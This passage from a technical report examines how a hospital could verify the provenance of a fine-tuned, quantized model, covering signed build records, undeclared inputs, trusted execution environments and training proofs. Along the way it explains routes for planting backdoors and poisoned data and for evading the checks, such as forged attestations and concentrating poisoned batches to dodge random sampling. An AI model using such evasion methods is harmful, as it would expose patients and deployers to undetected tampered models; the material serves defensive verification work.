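Tan and colleagues propose nearly the same list for training runs. They would publish the training settings and hardware details only as hashes, so that a contractor can keep them private and still prove them to an auditor later. But the hospital then can't check for itself that the run made three passes over the data instead of one. The hashes may not keep the settings very private either, because a competitor could hash likely combinations until one matches. Adding a long random number to the settings before hashing them prevents this.

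### The record for F

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) includes a detailed format for such records, called build provenance. Provenance is a statement that a particular platform produced certain artifacts by carrying out a described build. Fine-tuning fits this definition if the training run counts as the build and the weights as the artifact. Version 1.2 of the specification, announced in November 2025, adds a track on managing source code and remains compatible with version 1.1 (SLSA, 2025).

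Suppose D contains 40,000 discharge notes, and the contractor goes through them three times in batches of 32, which takes 3,750 steps. The record could look like this, with invented digests cut to four characters. A real record would be JSON text with full web addresses as type names.

```
type: in-toto statement, version 1
subject
    F                        sha256 7be2...
predicate type: SLSA provenance, version 1
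predicate
    buildDefinition
        buildType            hospital fine-tuning, version 1
        externalParameters
            baseModel        B at sha256 41d0...
            dataset          D at sha256 c95a...
            code             training repository, tag 1.4
            config           finetune.yaml
        internalParameters
            accelerators     8 GPUs with 80 GB each
        resolvedDependencies
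            B                sha256 41d0...
            D                sha256 c95a...
            code             gitCommit 5f3c...
            finetune.yaml    sha256 08fe...
            container image  sha256 e617...
            example order    sha256 2ab9...
    runDetails
        builder id           contractor's platform, isolated runs
        metadata
            invocationId     run 147
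            startedOn        2026-06-09T09:04:10Z
            finishedOn       2026-06-09T09:58:47Z
        byproducts
            training log     sha256 d04c...
signature: key of the contractor's platform
```

The build type identifies the stage and points to a document that explains how to read the other fields. The hospital and the contractor would have to write that document together. The external parameters are the values that the person who started the run could choose. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so the hospital must compare each one with what it expects and should reject any record with a parameter it doesn't recognise. The platform sets the internal parameters, which mainly help with debugging.

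The learning rate, the seed and the number of passes are in finetune.yaml. SLSA recommends moving settings into files like this because the hospital can then check one digest instead of twenty values. The container image is a packaged copy of the operating system and libraries, and its digest covers thousands of small files. The training log is a by-product not needed to run F, but an investigator could use it to confirm that the run took 3,750 steps.

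The builder id covers everyone and everything the hospital must trust to run the job and write the record faithfully, including hardware and staff. SLSA requires consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. The hospital can therefore accept the contractor's key on records that name the contractor's platform as the builder, but not on records that name the quantization service's platform.

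The main weakness for machine learning is the list of resolved dependencies, meaning everything the run fetched. At its highest build level, SLSA requires external parameters to be complete but requires only "best effort" completeness for dependencies. If the contractor requests "B, latest version" and leaves the digests to the dependency list, the most important inputs are subject only to the weaker requirement. In the record above, the contractor requests B and D by digest, which makes the digests part of the external parameters. The contractor should also cut off the run's network access so that the script can't download anything else.

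### How SLSA grades a record

The levels in SLSA's Build track are based on how hard it is to forge the record. Level 0 has no requirements. At level 1, the platform generates provenance automatically, but the record may be unsigned and incomplete, and anyone can forge it easily. The record is still useful for catching mistakes, such as training from the wrong version of a script.

Level 2 requires a hosted platform that signs the record itself, so that a consumer can detect later edits. At level 3 the platform must also keep runs from influencing one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the user's code. Training jobs can easily break the rule against runs influencing one another, because many store a processed copy of the dataset in a shared cache to save time, and one run could put altered examples there for the next run to use.

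A contractor's engineer who edits the training script can't forge a level 3 record. But if the contractor owns the platform, the hospital still has to trust the contractor as a company, whatever the level.

Google Cloud describes datasets as a new class of dependency and names the length and cost of training as challenges in adapting SLSA to AI. A software build usually finishes within hours, but a large training run can last weeks and restart many times after crashes. Each restart loads a saved checkpoint, which is an input and therefore needs a digest.

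SLSA's *Current activities* listed two more tracks as drafts in late November 2026. The Build Environment track is meant to detect tampering with the machine that runs the build. The Dependency track would have a platform sign a record for each outside component it lets in, and at the top level no component could enter by another route. That would help with the weak dependency list. The draft is aimed at malicious software packages, but a contractor could admit B and D in the same way.

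### Other formats and the three kinds of claim

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed its manifests for photographs and video. A manifest is a signed set of statements about a file, including a list of the earlier files used to make it, called ingredients. The original photograph is an ingredient of an edited one, and B and D would be ingredients of F. Ingredients can include their own manifests, so a file can carry its history. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that existing dataset formats can't hold an embedded manifest, and suggests a separate file that gives the dataset's address. Atlas, the Intel framework behind the seven requirements, uses C2PA for models.

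C2PA was designed for media such as photographs, and a manifest may name only one ingredient as the parent. That suits an edited photograph but not a merge of three models, because the other two would have to be listed as components.

A bill of materials is an inventory of what a product contains. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover models and datasets. They can record that F descends from B, which licence applies to each, and what the model is for. Both can also hold digests, and a publisher can sign the whole document as an attestation, so Sharif's objection that they document lineage without any cryptographic verification is only partly fair. A more serious limitation for the hospital is that a typical bill of materials contains little about the run, such as who started it and with which settings.

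CoSAI's three kinds of claim show how these formats differ:

| Format | Integrity: has the file changed? | Provenance: how did it come about? | Property: what is true of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | Main purpose | Only through added fields | Only through added fields |
| SLSA build provenance | Digest of the output | Main purpose | No |
| C2PA manifest | Yes | Ingredients and actions | Through added statements |
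| CycloneDX, SPDX | Digests of components | Ancestors and datasets, usually little on the run | Main purpose |

So far, publishers have made the most progress on integrity. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature, whereas support for signed provenance in the model-signing program was still only planned in September 2025. CoSAI places integrity before provenance in its maturity levels, which progress from signed files to links between models and their dependencies, and then to structured records that software can check against a policy.

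The hospital can use several formats together. The contractor can sign F's files with OMS, describe the run in SLSA provenance and list licences in CycloneDX. Each document should identify F by the same root digest, so that anyone can check that they describe the same model.

### Inputs that are easy to miss

In data preparation, people usually record the finished dataset and forget the code that selected it. Suppose the hospital exported 52,000 notes and a script removed duplicates and very short notes, leaving 40,000. The record needs digests of both the export and the script, because a small change to the script's length limit could remove nearly every note from one ward. If the script also deletes patients' names, the list of names it uses is another input to record.

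The order of the examples matters too. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can disrupt training, or teach a model chosen behaviour, just by reordering clean training data. A random seed determines the order only if the code, the library versions and the number of parallel processes stay the same, so storing the order itself is safer. For three passes over D, this takes 120,000 four-byte numbers, or 480 kB.

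Fine-tuning has its own seed, used for instance to set the starting values of any new weights. A contractor could try fifty seeds and deliver the run with the best test score, which would inflate the score. The base weights are an obvious input, but many records identify them only by a name on a hub instead of a digest. Less obvious inputs include a checkpoint left over from an earlier run and any other model that wrote or graded training examples.

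A merge combines the weights of several models without further training. One common method starts from a shared ancestor B and adds scaled differences:

M = B + λ₁(F₁ − B) + λ₂(F₂ − B)

The three models and the two scaling factors are all inputs. B cancels out only if the factors add up to 1. Suppose the contractor merges F with a public medical model to improve its vocabulary and records only F. A backdoor in the public model could then reach the hospital with no record of where it came from. Merging needs no training hardware, so somebody can easily do it on a laptop, outside the platform that writes the records.

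Calibration data is the easily missed input in quantization. Many methods run a few hundred sample texts through the model to find which weights need the most precision. Different texts produce a different Q from the same F. If the service calibrates with real discharge notes, the record must also show that it used patient data. The record also needs the quantization tool's version and compiler settings.

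#### Error figures for quantization

Sharif's draft internet standard defines a detailed record for quantization. It contains digests of the model before and after quantization, the method, and a digest of the quantization program. For each layer, it also gives the largest and the mean squared difference between the original and rounded weights. Abnormally high errors in a layer may mean that someone changed it on purpose. Sharif leaves the thresholds to implementers.

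Recording the largest rounding error as well as the mean can help detect a change to a single weight. Suppose a layer has 16.8 million weights, and 4-bit rounding moves each to the nearest of 16 levels spaced 0.01 apart. Correct rounding moves no weight by more than 0.005, and the mean squared error is about 0.000008. If an attacker moves one weight by 0.028, the mean barely changes, but the largest error is more than five times the 0.005 limit.

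If the hospital sets the limit at 0.006 to allow for differences between tools, a patient attacker can round a weight the wrong way whenever it lies within 0.001 of the midpoint between two levels. If the weights are evenly spread, a fifth of them fall in that range. Sharif's list of threats also includes models that look harmless at full precision and misbehave once quantized. If the contractor has prepared F so that ordinary rounding triggers the misbehaviour, the rounding errors will look normal.

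The draft is not a standard. Sharif submitted it as an individual in March 2026. Its stated expiry date is 2 October 2026, so it has lapsed unless Sharif has renewed it. A designer can still use its fields, since anyone who holds both F and Q can recompute the errors.

#### Format conversion

People rarely think of converting a model's file format as a transformation, because it may leave every weight unchanged. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could have taken over a Hugging Face service that converts models to a safer format. The attacker could then have altered models that users sent for conversion and offered altered files to other projects under the service's name.

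Even a legitimate conversion produces new digests, so users need a record of it. If the record includes the digests before and after and the exact version of the converter, anyone can repeat the conversion and compare the weights. CoSAI expects hubs to keep converting models for redistribution. A hub that does so is an operator and, like any other operator, should sign a record of the conversion.

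### How often people leave inputs out

Undeclared inputs are the main reason a record made in good faith fails. Every declared input matches its digest and the signature is valid, but an undeclared input has changed the result.

Data Version Control (DVC) is a free program for managing machine learning pipelines. Its users write a file that lists the command, inputs, settings and outputs of each stage. When something changes, DVC reruns only the stages whose listed inputs or settings are affected and reuses the old results of the others. If the list is incomplete, DVC can reuse a result that no longer matches the code. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) calls this stale reuse and measures how common the problem is among DVC users.

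The study used 714 public DVC pipelines, collected in October 2026, with a total of 38,083 commits, or saved changes. For each commit, it compared the stages DVC's rule would rerun with a second list of inputs, which an analysis program had compiled from the code. The program followed each script's imports to find other local code it used, looked for configuration files mentioned by name, and ignored changes to comments and formatting.

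DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs, but in 3.3% of commits it reused at least one stage whose code or configuration had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. Across the latest versions of the pipelines, 54% of the Python stages used local code that they didn't declare, and 6% didn't declare their own main script.

The two researchers examined 40 of the stale reuses by hand. In 36, the undeclared input was real, and in 14 of those the change plausibly altered the result. The other 22 were harmless changes such as extra logging. By this estimate, about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that was probably wrong. Evaluation stages had the highest rate of stale results, at 4.9% of those reused, compared with 2.8% for training. For the hospital, a stale evaluation result would mean a test report that describes an earlier test.

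The Assessor's Office of Cook County, Illinois, publishes the pipeline for the model that produces its initial home valuations. Until August 2024, the office did not declare the scripts that the pipeline's stages ran. In January 2024 someone corrected a line in the evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 when it should have set 1 as the minimum. The script feeds statistics on whether assessments are fair across cheap and expensive homes. DVC would have kept the old statistics because the script was undeclared. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before the office declared its scripts, and in none of the 141 afterwards.

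They also tried to rerun 40 flagged stages to see whether the output really changed. Only three completed with consistent results. The output had changed in one of these, where someone had added 13 features to an undeclared settings file. Many of the others failed because files or software packages were missing, which is also a sign of incomplete declarations.

Many public DVC projects are coursework or hobby projects, so a careful company may have a lower rate of stale reuse. The true rate in these public projects is probably higher than 3.3%, because the analysis program can't detect files whose names the code computes at runtime, or data stored elsewhere.

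### Finding inputs automatically

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared several rules for deciding what to rerun:

| Rule | Stage runs needed | Commits with stale code or configuration | The same, counting software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Declared inputs only | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared inputs and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, plus environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
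| Declared inputs, but rerun everything if an undeclared file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code to the list removed most of the stale reuse for very little extra computing. In the last column, any change to a list of required libraries counts as relevant to every Python stage. That is probably too strict, but nobody can tell from the code alone which library updates matter. The contractor's record for F covers the libraries with the digest of the container image.

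Besides reading the code in advance, one can find inputs by logging each file that the program opens during the run. This also catches files whose names the program computes as it goes. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla recommend combining the two methods but didn't test the combination, so their figures don't measure how much a run-time log would add. For the hospital, the log is more valuable than reading the code, because it would show a second dataset that the contractor forgot to declare. It will also list thousands of system files, which the contractor can leave out if they belong to the recorded container image.

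Occasional full reruns can check the list. If the hospital reruns a fraction ρ of the reused stages, a missing input that affects n releases goes undetected with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, or about 12% when ρ is 10% and n is 20. Finding one missing input doesn't fix the others, though. In the replay, rerunning 10% of reused stages and declaring each missing input when it was found reduced the commits with stale reuse by only 22%. Switching a project to automatic lists after its first such discovery reduced them by 55%, and using automatic lists from the start reduced them by 87%.

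### Checking records at release

Records are useful only if someone rejects models whose records are missing or wrong. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate, a program that decides whether a model may be released for use. For each required check, the gate compares the signed evidence with a policy that specifies who may sign it, how old it may be and which inputs it must cover.

They tested the gate on nine kinds of manipulation or error, such as reusing a test from another deployment or letting the model's own developers certify it. The gate stopped eight. A simpler gate that only verified signatures and the policy version stopped three, and one that released a model whenever all scheduled checks passed stopped one. All three gates missed the case in which someone had changed how a fairness test defined its groups and the test's list of inputs didn't include that definition. Verifying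 the evidence for nine checks took less than a millisecond, so speed is no reason to choose a simpler gate.

The gate that Tan and colleagues propose for models from outside looks for six release claims besides the training record:

- the model's name, version and digest
- a file format that can't run hidden code
- a declaration of any code that comes with the model
- the results of malware scans
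- a summary of tests
- the permissions the model needs, such as network access

The training claims are signed attestations tied to the model's digest, and the release claims form a CycloneDX bill of materials with the evidence attached. The gate checks the format, verifies any signatures and scans the files. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and requests a safer format or a signed record. If an isolated trial run then shows unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

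The hospital can enforce some of these claims without trusting whoever made them. If the record for Q declares that the model needs no network access, the hospital can run Q on a server without any, and a false declaration does little harm. The hospital can't enforce claims about training data this way. Tan and colleagues offer a design and a plan for testing it but no measurements so far, so it isn't clear how often the gate would delay harmless models. If most open models are quarantined because they lack records, staff will probably start approving them by habit.

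### Records for single training examples

The digest of D shows which dataset the contractor used, but a patient may want to know whether the contractor trained on their own notes. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, present a system called FG-Trac that keeps records for each example. It has five logs:

- a link from each person to a coded identifier
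- whether each example served for training, validation or testing
- for models that combine several kinds of data, how much weight each kind received
- how much each training example influenced particular predictions
- the time, cost and model version of each training event

FG-Trac combines the entries in a hash tree and publishes the root on a blockchain, so patients can later check that nobody has changed the entries about them.

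To estimate influence, FG-Trac compares gradients. The gradient of an example lists how the model's error on it would change with each weight. For a training example s and a prediction on another example t, the score is the sum over saved checkpoints c:

I(s → t) = Σ ∇ℓ(θ_c, t) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, s)

θ_c stands for the weights at checkpoint c and ℓ for the error. A positive score means training on s also reduces the error on t. In a test on small photographs, one picture of a deer scored about 9 to 12 for other deer and about −1.6 for frogs, cats and horses.

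The costs varied a lot:

| Training task | Time per pass, without and with FG-Trac | Size of the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 small photographs | 9.31 s, 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
| Brain scans of 871 people | 0.53 s, 1.31 s | 1.1 GB |
| Brain scans of 582 people | 0.28 s, 0.83 s | 0.5 GB |

Accuracy and prediction time hardly changed. The logs for the photographs took about 200 bytes per image per pass. At that rate, three passes over D would take only 24 MB. The influence scores, however, take a lot of computation. Scoring all 40,000 notes at five checkpoints requires 200,000 gradients, while the training itself requires only 120,000. Each gradient has 8 billion entries if the contractor trains all of F's weights. The hospital would do better to log which notes the contractor used and when, and to skip the scores.

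The hospital should also change how FG-Trac encodes identities, because the system hashes each person's identifier with SHA-256 without a key. If the hospital uses eight-digit patient numbers, there are only 100 million possibilities, and anyone with a laptop could hash them all and match them to the log. A keyed hash, which adds a secret that only the hospital knows, prevents this.

FG-Trac also relies on the contractor to run the logging code as designed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who switches the code off before the root goes to the blockchain can leave out anything. They suggest trusted execution environments and hardware attestations as a remedy.

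## Obtaining evidence that a recorded transformation took place

If a quantization service quantizes F′ but records F as the input, every digest and signature check will still pass. To detect this, the hospital needs evidence about the computation itself. Someone can repeat the quantization, or the service can run it on hardware or with software that produces evidence as it runs.

### Giving the same job to several operators

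The hospital could send F to two independent quantization services. Both get the same tool in the same container image, the same settings and the same calibration texts, and each signs a record with the digest of its output. If the digests match, either both services did the work as described or both went wrong in the same way. An in-toto layout can set a minimum number of operators whose records must agree.

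*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer who works on decentralised networks, points out that extra operators help integrity but harm confidentiality. One honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy, but every operator that holds a secret could leak it. If two companies each quantize F, both see the model, which may have memorised parts of the discharge notes. Fine-tuning twice would mean giving all 40,000 notes to a second contractor, which the hospital's lawyers may well forbid.

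Each additional operator has to repeat the full run. When two digests differ, the hospital knows something is wrong but needs a third run to find out which result to reject. Two services can also agree on a wrong result without colluding, for example if both installed the same malicious version of a library.

The model can be any size, but honest runs have to produce identical files. That is realistic for quantization if both services use the same container image and type of processor. The two environments have to match in detail, since Liu and Tsai found that a compiler setting can change the output.

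### Rerunning a stage

The hospital can also repeat a stage itself. Quantizing a model of F's size usually takes less than an hour on one machine. A hospital that can do this might not need to pay a service, so rerunning is perhaps more useful to a regulator or to someone who receives Q later.

Training is harder to repeat because of rounding. Computers store weights with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

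A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and some operations add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. The order also depends on the type and number of GPUs and the version of the math library. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a difference in the last digit at step 1 can spread to nearly every weight by step 3,750. The two models will probably behave much the same, but their digests will be completely different.

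Training software can usually force operations to run in a fixed order, but this slows training. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2021), Zhuang and colleagues found that it increased the training time of image models by up to 746% on one type of GPU and up to 196% on another. The overhead is probably lower for language models, because they spend most of their time on large matrix multiplications, which usually run in a fixed order anyway. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma repeated the start of a small training run with 100 million weights on the same hardware and got bit-for-bit identical results.

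According to its record, F took 55 minutes on eight GPUs. At a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, a second run would cost about $22. Even with the worst overhead that Zhuang and colleagues measured, it would take under eight hours and cost about $185. For a small fine-tuning job, a complete rerun may therefore be the best evidence available. The contractor has to turn on the deterministic settings for the original run, and the second run has to use the same type of GPU and the same container. The hospital should test a 50-step rerun before it writes the requirement into a contract. A rerun can't reveal poisoned notes in D, because both runs would train on them.

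Repeating an entire training run is too expensive when it takes weeks on thousands of GPUs. Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 as an attempt to verify a run by repeating only part of it. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records the order of the data. The verifier then repeats a few of the intervals, normally those in which the weights changed most, and accepts small differences from the saved weights to allow for rounding.

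Attackers can exploit that allowance. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues fabricated a series of checkpoints and slightly altered the training data so that each checkpoint appeared to lead to the next, which took less computation than honest training. In 2023, Fang and colleagues described forgeries that require even less. Storage is also an obstacle, because saving F every 100 steps would produce 37 checkpoints, each with 16 GB of weights and 64 GB for the running averages that a common training method keeps, about 3 TB in total. Liu and Sharma consider this impractical for large models.

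### Running the stage in a trusted execution environment

With a trusted execution environment, nobody has to repeat the work, because the processor signs evidence about the program that is doing it. For F, the procedure would be:

1. The contractor packages the operating system, libraries and training program into one image. The hospital reviews the image and computes the digest that the processor should report, called the measurement.
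2. The processor measures the image as it starts.
3. The training program generates a new key pair. It puts the digest of the public key and a random number chosen by the hospital into a free field of the hardware attestation, and the processor signs the attestation.
4. The program hashes B and D, trains F, hashes F and signs the transformation record with its new private key, which never leaves the TEE.
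5. The hospital checks the processor's certificates, the measurement, the random number and the signature on the record.

Step 3 ties the key to the measured program, so no other program on the machine can sign a record with it. The random number stops the contractor from reusing an attestation from an earlier run. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes much the same procedure for scientists, who would run their published code in a TEE and attach the attestation to the results. It notes that AMD's and Intel's attestations work in broadly similar ways.

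*Laminator* (2024) was the first framework to use hardware attestation for claims about machine learning models. To produce what it calls a verifiable property card, a verifier receives a bundle of attestations and certificates, checks the certificates against the processor's manufacturer, and combines the attestations. The prototype uses SGX, an older Intel technology that isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

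#### GPUs and the cost of protection

Training F requires GPUs, so the protected area must include them too. NVIDIA gives each of its current data-centre GPUs a private signing key during manufacture and supports protected workloads on up to eight connected GPUs. The hospital then checks one attestation from the processor and another from the GPUs. It also has to trust NVIDIA's design, which is proprietary. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that the design is so complex that outside researchers find it difficult to inspect.

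In 2024, Chrapek and colleagues reported an overhead of less than 10% for running Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights in Intel's TEEs, without GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured training on a machine with eight B200 GPUs:

| Model | Time per step without protection | With protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
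| 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, of which only some work on each token | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The extra time went into encrypting the traffic between GPUs, while the calculations ran at full speed. If the 13% also applied to the contractor's GPUs, F's run would take about 7 minutes longer.

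Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and their measurements cover only one machine and leave out start-up and attestation. Protected mode blocks direct transfers between the network and GPU memory, so a run across many machines has to use a slower route, and they did not measure how much slower. At the CC Summit (2026), NVIDIA presented its plans for attesting racks with dozens of GPUs as one system. The largest training runs would need something like this.

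#### From start-up to output

The measurement describes the software at start-up. If an attacker later exploits a bug in a library inside the TEE, the attestation still contains the approved measurement. The attacker could swap the weights after the program has hashed them, or send a request to a cheaper model in the same virtual machine.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system that ties an output to the operation that produced it. When a developer compiles the program, EVOLVE rewrites it so that calls to functions selected at run time and most writes to memory go through a small monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. The monitor allows only the operation the user requested to write to the output. It records in four flags whether the operation began, whether it finished, and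 whether any forbidden writes or calls occurred. The hardware attestation then covers the input, the output and the flags.

On average, a request took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. In the worst case, it took 3.73 times as long. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so programs that write often and calculate little slow down the most.

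The largest model took up 29 MB, and F is about 550 times that size. EVOLVE also can't monitor what a GPU writes, and Chantasantitam and colleagues tested it only for running models, not for training them. For now, the hospital has to rely on the start-up measurement and a training image with as little software as possible.

### When someone can open the machine

In autumn 2025, researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which are physical attacks on TEEs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that someone with access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could extract a key that signs Intel attestations, and that TEE.fail does this in about 15 minutes. The TEE.fail researchers then forged an attestation with a nonsensical measurement, and it passed Intel's standard check at the highest level of trust. TEE.fail also works against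 AMD's current protection, and SecurityWeek reported that it breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation because GPU attestation relies on the processor's TEE.

*πCreds* (2026) cites two other attacks with the same effect. One forged AMD attestations, and the other gave a cloud's control software read and write access to Intel-protected virtual machines.

A forged attestation can contain any measurement and any digests. A dishonest contractor could buy one server, extract the key at its own office and sign a record of a run that never happened, without attacking the data centre where it claims to have trained F.

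The manufacturers do not intend to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. A real fix would require new memory-encryption hardware, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for that.

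This is a problem for Atlas, in which Spoczynski and colleagues treat the compute provider as an adversary but leave physical attacks out of scope, even though the provider has the machines and can open them. Chantasantitam and colleagues make the same two assumptions. The assumptions are compatible if the adversary is an intruder or an administrator who works remotely, and TEEs protect well against both. The evidence is much weaker if the provider itself has decided, as a company, to cheat.

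How much physical attacks matter depends on who runs the machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that an attack in a large cloud's data centre would be hard to keep quiet, because someone would have to get equipment past guards and biometric checks and install it on a running server, and several people would know. A large cloud company would also be risking its whole business for one customer's model. A contractor with a server in a back room would not have to get past that security. An attestation from a large cloud is therefore probably good evidence for the hospital, but only if it really comes from that cloud.

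#### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation doesn't show who has the machine. Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a data centre sign a certificate containing the unique identifier of each processor. The hospital compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation. If the contractor forged the attestation with a key from its own server, the identifiers would differ. The comparison adds about 5 milliseconds to the usual check and works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although Sakurai had to test Arm's version on an emulator.

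Sakurai compares this with four other schemes:

| Scheme | Who confirms where the machine is | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs machines | Each verifier has to decide which organisations to trust |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for cloud companies registered with it | AMD processors only, and not open to other organisations |
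| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security module | The module takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and can have flaws of its own |
| Proof of Cloud | A group of organisations with a shared register | Costly checks such as site visits, and a majority vote for each addition |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that Microsoft's Azure confirms that a protected machine is one of its own. Google's cloud did not do this for ordinary protected virtual machines, although Google was reportedly working on it. Anyone could therefore run Google's published firmware on their own server and get an attestation that looked the same. The hospital should ask what confirmation the contractor's cloud offers before accepting a TEE as evidence.

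None of these schemes helps if the organisation that keeps the machine is the attacker. They move the hospital's trust from the contractor to the cloud company. That is still an improvement, because a false record would now require both to cheat.

#### Releasing a model only to approved software

Hardware attestation can also control who may run a finished model. The Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in 2026, keeps the weights encrypted until a server proves that it is running approved software. The server requests a single-use challenge from a key service and returns an attestation that includes the challenge and a temporary public key. If the software measurement is on the approved list, the service encrypts the model's key so that only that server can read it. The server must renew its permission regularly or stop and erase the key.

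According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. But the public demonstration uses made-up attestations, and its 91 tests leave out the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Pogorelec also notes that the service can't distinguish a legitimate signing key from one that an attacker has extracted. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* adds that approved software isn't necessarily safe, because if it has a function for exporting the weights, anyone who controls it can still export them.

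### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. The hospital already has D, but it could use such a proof to show a regulator how the contractor made F without handing over patients' notes. The verifier doesn't have to trust the contractor, the cloud or the makers of the chips.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the trainer first commits to the dataset by publishing the root of a hash tree. The system turns each training step into equations over whole numbers, and the trainer proves that the new weights satisfy them, given the old weights and the batch. Another part of the proof shows that the batch came from the committed dataset, if necessary without revealing which examples it contained. The system combines the proofs of all the steps into one. It can also enforce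 quotas, such as a maximum share of examples from one source.

To keep the equations manageable, the system trains only an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. It also replaces ordinary arithmetic with whole-number approximations, which increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3%. Akgül and colleagues report that proving each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with texts of 2,048 tokens. The final proof is about 4 to 6 MB and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

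At that speed, proving F's 3,750 training steps, which took 55 minutes to run, would take between 17.5 and 32.5 hours. If the figures refer to one text at a time, F's batches of 32 notes would raise this to between 23 and 43 days.

Even this is surprisingly fast compared with earlier work. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. Training only an adapter saves some work, but the proof must still cover calculations that pass through the whole model. A designer should ask for a demonstration on a model of the intended size before relying on the reported times.

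More recent work aims to verify much larger training runs. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 proposal by Peigné and colleagues for verifying the training of the most advanced models, but describe it as a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware.

A proof also establishes only the conditions written into its equations. If a programmer leaves out the condition that the optimizer used the declared learning rate, for example, a dishonest trainer can use a different rate and still produce a valid proof.

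### Random checks during training

Training Witnesses, the system that Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, records every training step and repeats a random sample of them. It does this during the run, on the same machine and with the same compiled program, so rounding differences are much less of a problem than in a later rerun.

1. The system exports the training step as a self-contained program and records its hash.
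2. At each step, it records a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state, before and after the update.
3. It then derives a random number from these entries, which decides whether to repeat the step. The trainer can't know in advance which steps the system will check.
4. If it selects the step, it runs the exported program again on the same inputs and compares the results.
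5. It signs each entry with a key that it uses only once and chains the entry to the previous one.

The verifier needs the starting weights, the finished model and the chain. It checks every link, computes the fingerprint of the finished model and looks for it in the chain. This takes far less computation than training, and the verifier does not have to hold the whole chain in memory.

The system multiplies each weight matrix by a small set of fixed random vectors and hashes the products, because hashing all the weights at every step would be slow. With l vectors, any change to the matrix that leaves the products the same must alter at least l + 1 weights within a single row.

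Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With 1% of steps checked, a run of the model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. F has four times as many weights as that model.

#### How many steps to check

If the contractor uses undeclared data in k steps and the system repeats each step with probability p, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, assuming that every repeat of a dishonest step reveals it:

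| Steps with undeclared data | Detected when checking 1% of steps | Detected when checking 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 8 | 8% | 99.6% |
| 250 | 92% | Almost always |

In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly over the run, and their system would usually catch an attacker who spread 250 documents that way. But 250 documents fit into eight of F's batches, and an attacker who concentrated them there would escape 92% of the time. It isn't certain that documents concentrated this way would still plant a backdoor. F's run is short enough that the contractor can check half the steps, which would add roughly half an hour.

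#### Gaps in the checks

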